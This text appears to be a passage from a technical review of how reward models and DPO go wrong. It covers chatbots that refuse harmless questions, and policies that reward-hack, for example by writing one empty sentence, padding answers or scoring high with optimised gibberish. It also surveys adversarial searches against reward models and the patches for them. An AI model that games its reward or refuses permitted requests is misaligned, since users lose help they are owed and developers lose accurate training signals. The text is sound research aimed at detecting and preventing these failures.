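| Helpfulness only | 91.4% | 11.5% |

The models trained only on harmlessness did far worse than guessing on harmless questions. They seem to have learned that refusals win, without seeing enough harmless questions where a refusal should lose. Adding the helpfulness comparisons raised their accuracy by 58 percentage points, as the coverage explanation predicts. But those comparisons also used a different standard for choosing the better answer, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to coverage.

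*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the same team as the 2022 study, attributes their chatbot's evasiveness to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive answers to harmful inputs. The two explanations are compatible, since the labels explain why the reward model favored refusals on harmful questions, and the lack of harmless questions explains why it also favored them on questions about yogurt.

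Lee and colleagues report that the problem doesn't arise on another dataset, BeaverTails, because its prompts are genuinely harmful and should be refused. One of their examples suggests that this isn't always true. The chatbot was asked which animals a person can hunt for fun. It refused when told to be 100% harmless, but with equal weights it listed several animals and advised checking local laws and getting a licence, which is a better answer to a question about a legal activity.

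Adding the missing data doesn't necessarily restore full accuracy. On RewardBench's pairs about dangerous requests, Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models were right 95.8% of the time, but their models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were right only 41.6% of the time. They trace such losses to neurons that both objectives use. About half of the most active neurons were the same for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 10 points, whereas switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2. Larger reward models might separate the two objectives more easily.

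Developers can also penalise unnecessary refusals directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores answers to harmless prompts by averaging a general reward model's score with a reward from GPT-5-mini, which rates refusals from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a complete shutdown. This method requires developers to know which prompts are harmless, and an unusual but innocent question could be mislabelled as harmful.

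The conflict score might miss rewarded refusals because the log-probabilities in Liu and colleagues' examples appear to be totals over all the tokens in an answer, and a total falls with every extra token. Suppose a refusal has 15 tokens with a typical probability of 40% each, and a useful answer about yogurt has 100 tokens with a typical probability of 50% each. The totals are −14 and −69, so the refusal ranks first under the reference model, as it does under the reward model, and no conflict appears. Dividing by the number of tokens gives −0.92 and −0.69, which puts the useful answer first and reveals the conflict. A developer could also use a second reward model trained on different data, which is how Lee and colleagues discovered the problem.

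## Searching on purpose for bad answers that score well

The conflict score can only find mistakes in answers that the reference model already writes. Developers can look further by training another language model to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly. They can then add those answers to the reward model's training data.

### Training a policy to find the errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version of this Adv-RM. The team, from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology, needed a way to recognise bad answers without asking people, so they used a second reward model. They train a policy to write answers that the reward model under test, called the target, scores highly and the second model scores low. The policy earns:

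target's score − λ × second model's score

This formula applies only if the target's score is above the initial policy's average score on the same prompt. Otherwise, the policy receives a much lower reward.

The weight λ is large, between 8 and 12 in the experiments, because two reward models can give the same good answer different scores. Suppose answer A scores 6 from the target and 2 from the second model, while answer B scores 1 and −2. With λ at 1, the policy's reward is 4 for A and 3 for B, so training favors A, even though both models score it higher than B. With λ at 10, the reward is −14 for A and 21 for B, so training favors B.

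Bukharin and colleagues first tested the method with a gold reward model. An attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time on training prompts. Weighting the two models equally reduced the success rate to 16%. Removing the minimum score for the target reduced it to zero, presumably because the policy then wrote answers that both models scored low.

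They then attacked three leading reward models. Here an attack succeeded if the target scored the policy's answer above another answer but the judge ranked the two the other way around. The last column is for a policy that was simply trained against the target for three times as long as was best for its quality.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
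|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The human figures come from four people judging about 50 pairs per method. Llama 405B's judgments matched theirs on two targets but missed most of the bad answers found for Llama-Nemotron 70B, so a language model can be a poor judge of such answers.

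Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. The other reward models rarely gave these answers high scores, partly because the search rejects any answer that the second reward model also scores highly. The search therefore can't find errors that both models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

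### When disagreement is a sign of poor quality

The gold-model experiment also tested how well quality can be predicted from disagreement between two reward models trained on the same data and differing only in random seed. Among the initial policy's ordinary answers, disagreement predicted almost nothing about quality: its correlation with the gold score was −0.05. Among answers from the Adv-RM policy, the correlation was −0.70.

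Part of this difference is probably statistical, because a correlation tends to be stronger when the quantities vary more, and the Adv-RM policy produced much larger disagreements. But to explain the whole difference, disagreement would have to vary about 20 times as much among the Adv-RM answers as in the other group, assuming the underlying relationship and the noise were the same in both.

Two reward models can give an ordinary answer different scores because either one scores it too high or too low. When their scores for an Adv-RM answer differ widely, the second model has nearly always scored it low, which is evidence that the answer is poor.

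Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement between reward models is better used to find bad answers than to penalise a policy throughout training, as the cautious ensemble rules do. Most answers early in training are ordinary, and on those the penalty would mainly add noise. In the gold-model experiment, policies trained with Adv-RM reward models did at least as well as those trained with ensembles.

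### Adding the bad answers to the training data

To correct the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each bad answer with an above-average answer from the initial policy and label the bad one as rejected. The current reward model scores the bad answer higher in every pair, so each pair is an example of an error to correct. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, attack it and repeat. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

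Nobody checks these labels. This is reasonable when nearly every attack succeeds, but at a success rate of 79%, about a fifth of the labels would be wrong or doubtful. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the reward model overfitted to the bad answers because they were too similar to one another.

With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model experiment, its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality didn't fall afterwards. Developers who can measure true quality and stop training at the peak would gain little. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard training.

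The overtrained policy in the table above rarely wrote answers as bad as those from Adv-RM, and many of its answers were good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. Yet correcting the reward model's errors on the extreme answers also protected ordinary training. The extreme answers may contain stronger forms of features that an ordinary policy exploits more mildly, but the experiment didn't test this.

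### Nonsense that outscores good answers

The Adv-RM policy mostly produces recognisable language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, instead searched among strings that aren't in any language. They used reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, and they needed only the scores from the reward model they were targeting. One of the targeted models, based on Llama, ranked first on RewardBench 2. The table gives average scores over 100 prompts.

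| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised nonsense | +43.78 | +14.81 |

All 800 strings optimised for the Llama-based model outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A second version of the search averaged +33.64 on that model and +16.86 on the Qwen-based one.

The random tokens are an important control because they test whether reward models overvalue unfamiliar text in general. Both models correctly gave them low scores. The nonsense that the search started from was also unfamiliar, and it averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model. The high scores therefore belong to particular strings among unfamiliar text that mostly scores low.

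These peaks are extremely rare. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues scored eight random strings, and the best of the eight was typically 1.1 points above their average. If the scores were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.8. GPT-5's answers would then be 27 standard deviations above the average random string, and the optimised nonsense about 60. Even if the real distribution has fatter tails, best-of-N on random strings is very unlikely to find such a peak. Reinforcement learning can find one because it moves towards the peak in small steps, using each rise in score to guide the next step.

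An ordinary training run with a KL penalty probably wouldn't produce these strings. If each token of the nonsense had a log-probability 10 points lower under the reference model than a token of ordinary text, the difference over 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in the experiment, would be about 20,000. The nonsense scores 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers, so the extra reward would outweigh the penalty only if the penalty's coefficient, β, were below about 0.0013. The penalty would be smaller for repetitive nonsense, because language models predict repetition well. An answer that only lacks punctuation is much closer to normal text, so the penalty gives less protection against the kind of answer that Adv-RM finds.

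### Wide peaks and a failed search

How easily training reaches a peak depends partly on the peak's width. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues measured this in *Reward Under Attack* (2026) for process reward models, which score each step of a solution, not just the final answer. They searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to competition maths problems. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95 on the eight solutions used in the search. The same tokens raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions to problems from the following year's competition.

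They then altered the tokens slightly and recorded how the score changed. Random tokens gave scattered, low scores. The optimised tokens sat on a wide peak, with 2.2 times the volume measured around the random ones. A wide peak is easier for a policy to find, but may also be easier to correct, since one training example could lower the scores of many similar answers.

The search mostly failed on two models with 7 billion parameters. It raised one model's score only from 0.29 to 0.35, and it lowered the score of the other, a Qwen model, from 0.66 to 0.44. The Qwen model was less robust than this result suggested. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, which promised to solve the problem step by step. This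 scored well because the Qwen model gives an answer the score of its worst step, and the sentence contains no mistake.

The first search added tokens to existing solutions, so it could not have found an answer that contained no solution. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a reward model gives no bad answers high scores, since another search method may find answers that the failed one could not.

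### Using a reward model to find its own failures

Adv-RM needs a second reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use only the reward model's own scores and look for errors in both directions. Their method, REFORM, builds each answer one token at a time:

1. To find good answers that score too low, a language model trained on the human preferences proposes its five most likely next tokens. The algorithm picks one that leads to a low reward.
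2. To find bad answers that score too high, a language model trained on the reversed preferences proposes the tokens. The algorithm picks one that leads to a high reward.

In both cases, the algorithm also uses each token's probability to keep the text readable. The language model is supposed to determine whether the answer is good or bad, while the reward model steers the answer towards a wrong score. Developers don't need a list of suspicious features for this search.

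Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier work suggested that these have the most influence on training. They kept a new answer only if it reversed the ranking of the original pair. For example, the judges had compared two harmful answers about stealing personal data, and the reward model gave the preferred one 3.4 but gave a misspelt version of such an answer 6.0. They then trained a new reward model on the original and new pairs together. They added two new pairs for each pair selected, which enlarged the dataset by about 10%.

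They tested the new reward models on answers that another language model had altered by adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the new models' accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models, though capitalisation was an exception. REFORM had already found failures involving odd capitals, misspellings and padding, so this test mostly shows that the correction also works on new examples of the same kinds of error.

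Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset and from 63.3% to 62.7% on another. With 512 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so these drops could be due to chance. Training the existing reward model further on the new pairs alone lowered accuracy much more, from 68.8% to 51.5%, which is close to random guessing. The new examples apparently need to be mixed with the original data.

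Policies trained with the corrected reward model gave answers that were about as readable as before and that a Gemini model rated slightly less harmful. But the search missed many bad answers with high scores. Choosing from ten or more tokens at each step found more of them, but it made the text less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang don't consider their reward model universally robust, because generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

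### Does patching remove the peaks or move them?

Adv-RM stopped finding errors after two rounds, which could mean that few errors were left or that this search could no longer find them. A stronger test is to attack the corrected model again from a fresh start and measure how bad the worst remaining error is.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, did this with the same Qwen model, but averaged its step scores instead of taking the lowest. Their attacks edited correct solutions to school maths problems so that the final answer became wrong and the average score rose. The most effective edit added confident sentences that claimed to verify the wrong answer. If a solution has four steps averaging 0.7, adding four sentences that score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8. (Adding text can't raise the lowest score, so this attack works only against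 the average.)

They trained the reward model on the successful attacks and then ran new searches on 54 other problems. The search succeeded on eight of these problems before the correction and on two to four afterwards, depending on the run. The largest increase in score fell from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21, so it was still more than half its original size. The new searches used the same types of edit as the old ones, so this was a fairly easy test of the correction.

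Shihab and Afrin also proved that the share of regions a developer has corrected puts no useful limit on the worst error left, because the largest error may be in the last region. In a simulation with 576 regions, the worst remaining error was still 62% of the original maximum after the search had covered 96% of them. A guarantee needs two further facts, namely how far any bad answer can be from the nearest one that the developer has checked, and how quickly the error can change with distance:

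worst error ≤ largest error on checked answers + L × greatest distance to a checked answer

L is the most the error can change per unit of distance. Nobody knows its value for a large reward model, and it may be huge. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, nonsense text scored over +30 at its full length of 2,048 tokens, but only about +7 when cut to 1,792 tokens.

The most direct evidence that peaks move comes from Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a chatbot for clinical counselling on a reward model fitted to about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' judgements. A separate benchmark showed that the chatbot overoptimised. By the end of training, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". A language model had listed 20 bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as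 asking several questions at once.

Baldo and colleagues then added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply had at least one of these habits, and trained a new reward model. Its test accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. A policy trained on the new model overoptimised in the same way, though they report that it learned mostly different habits.

Their descriptions of the habits suggest a more mixed result. At least six of the 15 habits in the second run closely resemble earlier ones, including stacked questions, menus of options and long explanations of why a technique works, so the new pairs didn't fully correct even the known errors. One new habit was ending a conversation with a fragment such as "Talk soon." Most of the earlier habits had made replies longer, so the new reward model may have overcorrected, as can happen with flipped pairs.

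The choice of pairs may explain part of this failure. Adv-RM uses only pairs that the current reward model ranks wrongly. Baldo and colleagues took their preferred replies from the top quarter of reward scores and didn't require the rejected reply to score higher. The old reward model probably ranked many of these pairs correctly already, so training on them would have changed it little. Running both methods on the same task would show whether Adv-RM's pairs close more of the gaps.

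So far, patching seems to remove many of the errors that a given search can find, but a new search or a longer training run often finds others. This is a reason to keep searching while the policy trains. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a reward model against an opponent that produces mistakes during training, on the grounds that a model trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss new or subtler ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves the reward model unchanged. It trains one model to exploit the reward model and another to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal features, then uses the second to control how much reward the policy receives.

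Baldo and colleagues also keep the reward model fixed and add penalties as new habits appear. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent replies and can write one new penalty. Another model then checks every reply and subtracts half a point for each penalty that applies. On the counselling benchmark, ordinary training peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while training with penalties peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The penalties also helped when used with the retrained reward model.

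This method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in replies to at least two prompts. That works for a habit like starting with "Okay", which spreads to most replies. But a habit found in 1% of replies would appear at least twice in a sample of 32 only about 4% of the time, so a rare but harmful kind of answer could go unpenalised through many rounds of checking.

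## Preference training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model, so training has no separate score to exploit. But the policy still has to generalise from the same pairs, and it can make similar errors where the data is sparse.

### Turning a reward into a probability

DPO starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty: the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

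r = β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen answer − log-ratio of rejected answer))

Here the log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The quantity β × log-ratio is the implicit reward. A DPO policy therefore contains a reward model, and developers can compute its score for any answer.

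The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair. Multiplying both of their probabilities by the same number changes nothing, so the loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to other answers. Both of these policies have the same loss:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| Rejected | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answers in no pair | 60% | 56% | 95.6% |

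Policy A has learned what the judges wanted. Policy B has moved probability from both answers to ones that nobody compared, and its implicit reward is higher for those than for the chosen answer.

### The 2024 counterexample

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case with three possible answers. The reference model assigns the first two a probability of 50% each and the third a probability of zero. In the only training pair, the first answer is preferred to the second. A policy that assigns the three answers probabilities of 10%, 0% and 90% minimises the DPO loss. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't produce this policy, because multiplying the third answer's reference probability of zero by e^(r/β) still gives zero.

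The counterexample depends on that exact zero. Language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so any DPO policy is also the optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the pairs equally well. Perfect reinforcement learning on a poor reward model could therefore produce the same bad policy. Any advantage for reinforcement learning must come from how training selects among the policies that fit the data.

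Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight possible answers and small neural networks. The preference data covered only some of the prompt-answer pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overvalued some missing answers, but PPO with a KL penalty kept their probabilities low. PPO generates new answers during training and applies the penalty to them, whereas DPO processes only the answers in its dataset.

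A simple calculation shows when missing answers gain. Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable score per answer, and converts the scores to probabilities in the usual way. Each step on a pair raises the chosen answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leaves all the others alone. The probabilities still have to add up to one, so the other answers gain whenever the rejected answer is currently more likely than the chosen one. In this example, the policy starts out strongly favouring the rejected answer:

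| Change in each score | Chosen | Rejected | Answers in no pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 34.6% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 13.6% | 14.9% | 71.5% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 1.2% | 41.2% |

Answers that appear in no preference pair nearly double their share of the probability before the chosen answer catches up. If training stops early, most of the probability taken from the rejected answer has gone to these answers, which nobody judged.

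This seems to contradict a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) that a training step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer appears in no pair. The proof lets each answer's log-ratio change independently and doesn't require the probabilities to sum to one. It does show that DPO doesn't directly favour one missing answer over another. In the table above, the probabilities of all the missing answers grow or shrink by the same factor, regardless of quality. Real language models have no separate score for each answer, so training on one answer also changes the probabilities of others.

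### Where the probability goes in language models

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, tracked these changes token by token. Their work builds on several findings from 2025. Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can make the chosen answer much less likely even as its lead over the rejected one grows. Ren and Sutherland found that pushing down rejected tokens tends to move probability to tokens that were already likely.

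Li and colleagues found a more drastic outcome when they trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations, using a loss that averages the log-probability over an answer's tokens and has no reference model. The trained model put the best response first on 99.5% of 600 new lists. But when it generated text, almost every sample degenerated into repeating "textt", a token that the original model almost never used. That token had received 89% of the probability that training removed from other tokens. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tried collapsed similarly, some only after longer training.

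They traced the collapse to a change that barely affects the loss. Training had shifted the model's final internal state in nearly the same direction at every position, for both chosen and rejected answers. In four collapsed models, this shift lowered the scores of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from a collapsed model reduced the share of degenerate samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

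Ordinary DPO avoided the collapse. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages over tokens and drops the reference model. The third column gives the share of the displaced probability that went to a single token. The win rate is how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's text to the original model's.

| Loss | Training length | Share to one token | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
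|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 97% | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with reference model | 1× | 86% | 99% | 26% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 1× | 3% | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all parameters trained | 3× | 27% | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 4% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 4% | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss didn't prevent the collapse, so the reference model isn't what protects DPO. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how long each loss keeps changing the model. The gradient fades to about 1% of its initial strength once the chosen answer leads by five points on the Bradley-Terry scale. With β at 0.1, that lead requires a gap of 50 nats between the two log-ratios. DPO sums the log-probabilities over a whole answer, so an average answer of 182 tokens needs a gap of only about 0.3 nats per token. The per-token loss requires 42 nats on every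 token, which is enough to override the model's knowledge of ordinary language.

These results make the 2024 warning less general. Training with pairs can move probability to outputs that appear in no pair, but the amount depends heavily on the loss. DPO at its usual settings moved little to any single token. The measurements record individual tokens in rejected answers, so they would miss a shift towards a bad kind of answer made of ordinary words. SimPO also did harm without collapse when it started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Its win rate fell from 63% to 34% as training tripled in length, although hardly any samples were degenerate.

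Accuracy on test pairs was a misleading guide to the quality of a model's text. Across 17 training runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to write worse text, with a correlation of −0.78 between ranking accuracy and win rate. The runs used different losses and training lengths, so this doesn't mean that better ranking itself causes worse text.

### Two wins out of three count as much as 2,000 out of 3,000

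For answers that do appear in the pairs, Pan and colleagues derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the data's chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

policy's probability ∝ reference model's probability × (frequency among chosen answers / frequency among rejected answers)^(1/β)

Developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, the exponent, 1/β, is 10. If an answer wins twice as often as it loses, its likelihood relative to an answer that wins and loses equally often is multiplied by 2^10, or 1,024. The formula doesn't include the number of comparisons, so an answer that won two of its three comparisons gets the same boost as one that won 2,000 of 3,000. An answer that won its only comparison gets an unlimited boost.

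The formula also explains why the quality of the chosen answers matters so much in their experiments. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they took five answers of different quality, as scored by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with a fixed set of answers. When they always rejected the worst answer, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answers improved from low to best quality. When they always chose the best answer, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever answer they rejected.

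DPO apparently can't easily teach a model a quality that the chosen answers lack. Bad answers in the data may matter more than the second result suggests, because AlpacaEval 2 measures average quality on ordinary requests. A model could do well on it and still write a rare kind of harmful answer that no training pair had taught it to avoid.

### A bad answer that looks good, and a good one that looks bad

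When an answer is rare in the data, preference training can go wrong by chance in two ways. In Type I reward hacking, a bad answer looks good in the data, and the policy becomes more likely to produce it. In Type II reward hacking, a good answer looks bad, and the policy becomes less likely to produce it, which can leave the policy worse than before training.

The three-option problem from earlier is an exact example of Type I. If option 3 happens to win its only comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling as option 3 becomes more likely relative to option 1, so the policy ends up with a true reward of 0 instead of 1. This happens with probability at least 0.09 for any dataset of two or more comparisons and any positive β.

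A small change gives a case of Type II. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, answers B and C have a true reward of 0, and the reference model writes A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. The comparison pairs come from other models that rarely write A, so nearly all of them compare B with C. Each pair compares A with B with probability 1/n, where n is the number of pairs in the dataset. As before, there is a probability of at least 0.09 that the dataset contains exactly one comparison of A and B, and that B wins it. A model that minimises the DPO loss on this dataset never writes A, so the average true reward falls from 0.98 to 0.

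As in the original three-option problem, more data doesn't help in either case, and neither does a KL penalty if training reaches its optimum, because the implicit reward has no limit. Real training stops sooner, and β then makes a difference. Suppose training stops when B leads A by five points, and that B and C remain equally likely:

| β | Probability of A after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
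| 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | practically zero |

A β of 5 would protect A, but it would also prevent most useful learning. A one-point lead supported by thousands of comparisons would change the odds between two answers by only 22%.

A small KL divergence also doesn't guarantee safety. If the reference model writes each of three answers a third of the time, a policy that always writes the worst one has a divergence of only 1.1 nats. In the Type II example, replacing A with equal shares of B and C produces a divergence of 3.9 nats. Developers often allow larger divergences than these.

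POWER-DL, a training method from 2024, has a separate component for each failure. The first, POWER, is a form of pessimism. It trains the policy to do well even under an unfavourable reward that still fits the preference pairs fairly closely, so one lucky win is weak support for an answer. It also replaces the KL penalty with a weighted measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability.

Pessimism can't correct Type II, because it would lower A's score further for lack of evidence. The second component, dynamic labels, reduces the influence of the unreliable comparison. Dynamic labels work much like iterative data smoothing, but each label moves towards the preference the policy itself predicts. If this kept B's lead over A from growing past 0.05 points, A would keep about 97% of the probability even with β at 0.1.

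Dynamic labels could also preserve the reference model's errors. If the reference model strongly favours a bad answer and the data contain one correct comparison against it, dynamic labels would weaken the effect of that comparison. They work best when the reference model is usually right about answers that the data hardly cover.

POWER-DL reportedly outperformed DPO by up to 13.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. But both benchmarks average over many requests, so they can't measure how much of the improvement came from handling rare answers correctly.

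### Which model wrote the answers?

A pessimistic method needs some measure of how well the data cover an answer. Huang and colleagues proposed one solution in 2024, chi-squared preference optimisation, which penalises large increases over the reference model's probability much more heavily than DPO does. It adds the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty:

chi-squared divergence = ½ × average of (policy's probability / reference model's probability − 1)²

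The chi-squared divergence is an average over answers that the reference model generates. If a policy raises an answer's probability from 0.1% to 50%, the KL divergence is 2.8, but the chi-squared divergence is about 125. Adding the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty replaces the log-ratio of policy to reference probabilities in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm.

In the example near the start of this reference, an overvalued region grew from 0.1% to 96% of the policy's answers under a KL penalty with β at 1. With the chi-squared divergence added at the same β, it grows to only 0.9%. Like other pessimistic methods, this one would limit a rare but excellent kind of answer just as much.

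Distance from the reference model measures coverage only if the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs. That is often false. GPT-4 and a pool of other models wrote the answers in UltraFeedback, and a developer who trains a small open model on them can't look up how likely each answer was. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, designed a method for this situation, called PEPO. It works as follows:

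1. Divide the pairs into several subsets that share no data.
2. Train a separate policy on each subset with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss.
3. Put the policies' probabilities for each answer on a common scale, take the lowest one, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose three policies, on the common scale, assign 30%, 28% and 32% to a well-supported answer, and 60%, 2% and 3% to an answer that won one lucky comparison. PEPO uses the lowest value for each answer, 28% and 2%, so it makes the first answer 14 times as likely as the second. Training the policies on separate subsets matters because only one of them can then learn from the lucky comparison, whereas all the members of an ensemble trained on the same data would learn from it.

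PEPO's rule doesn't protect a rare good answer that loses one comparison by chance. The policy trained on that comparison gives the answer a very low probability, and PEPO keeps that value even if every other policy gives a higher one. PEPO addresses Type I reward hacking but can therefore make Type II worse.

Barla and colleagues also compare PEPO with a method that combines DPO with ordinary training on the chosen answers. These are the conditions under which each method has a guarantee of doing nearly as well as any policy that the data cover:

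| Method | Assumption about who wrote the answers | Policies covered by the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | The reference model wrote them | General |
| DPO plus training on chosen answers | The developer knows a policy that the data cover well | General, if the set of policies is convex |
| PEPO | None | Only those that store a separate probability for every answer |

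PEPO makes no assumptions about the data source, but the number of comparisons its guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible answers just ten tokens long, so the guarantee isn't useful for a real chatbot. Barla and colleagues regard finding a method that works for general policies and unknown data sources as the main open problem.

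Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained on UltraFeedback, where the assumptions of the other two methods don't hold, and measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2. Each figure comes from the method's best training epoch and is shown with its standard error.

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO plus chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
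| Mistral 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

With ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while with PEPO it rose and levelled off, as long as there were at least two or three policies. Adding more policies eventually made results worse on two of the models, because each policy then had fewer pairs to learn from. In a small artificial problem where the reference model did write the answers, PEPO's lead over the other methods narrowed, as the theory predicts.

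PEPO is slower to use because every policy has to evaluate each answer as it is written. An exact version proposes complete answers from one policy and rejects those to which the others assign low probability, which can take many attempts when the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest having the chatbot reply that it doesn't know after too many failed attempts. They used a faster approximation that combines the policies one token at a time. Neither version produces a single trained model, so PEPO can't easily serve as an intermediate stage of training.

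### Cautious DPO before further training

Many developers use DPO as an intermediate stage and then train the policy further with reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a high β in DPO made reward hacking worse in the later stage, even though a high β keeps the policy closer to the reference model during DPO.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback using three values of β, then trained each resulting model further on GSM8K's school maths problems. The proxy reward was the average score from three small reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback, and the true reward was the share of correct answers. They divided each reward by its starting value and subtracted the true reward from the proxy. Their measure of damage is the sum of this gap over every step of the run where the normalized proxy reward exceeds the normalized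 true reward.

| β in DPO | Damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β concentrates the policy's probability on fewer, less varied answers in a narrow region. In their account, the reward models disagree more about answers in that region, and further training quickly leads the policy to the ones these models overvalue.

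Damage rises with β at every step, so the rank correlation is 1.0. But with only three settings, unrelated numbers would fall in this order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues fitted a curve to find the best β, but they acknowledge that it has three adjustable constants, so it passes through the three points whatever their values.

Their measurements also do little to support the causal chain. Entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible tokens, was almost the same for all three policies (0.81 to 0.82). A proof in the appendix implies that a higher β should increase entropy, not reduce it. The high-β policy's answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the low-β policy's, so poor coverage doesn't explain the greater disagreement in any simple way.

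A more basic problem is that the damage measure ignores negative gaps, and the gap was negative for most of training. This means that the true reward had usually grown more than the proxy, each relative to its starting value. In the low-β run, the gap fell as far as −3 million, probably because the first batch contained no correct answers and the calculation divided later accuracy by almost zero. Any later batch with a correct answer would then have an enormous negative gap, which could by itself give the low-β run a low damage score.

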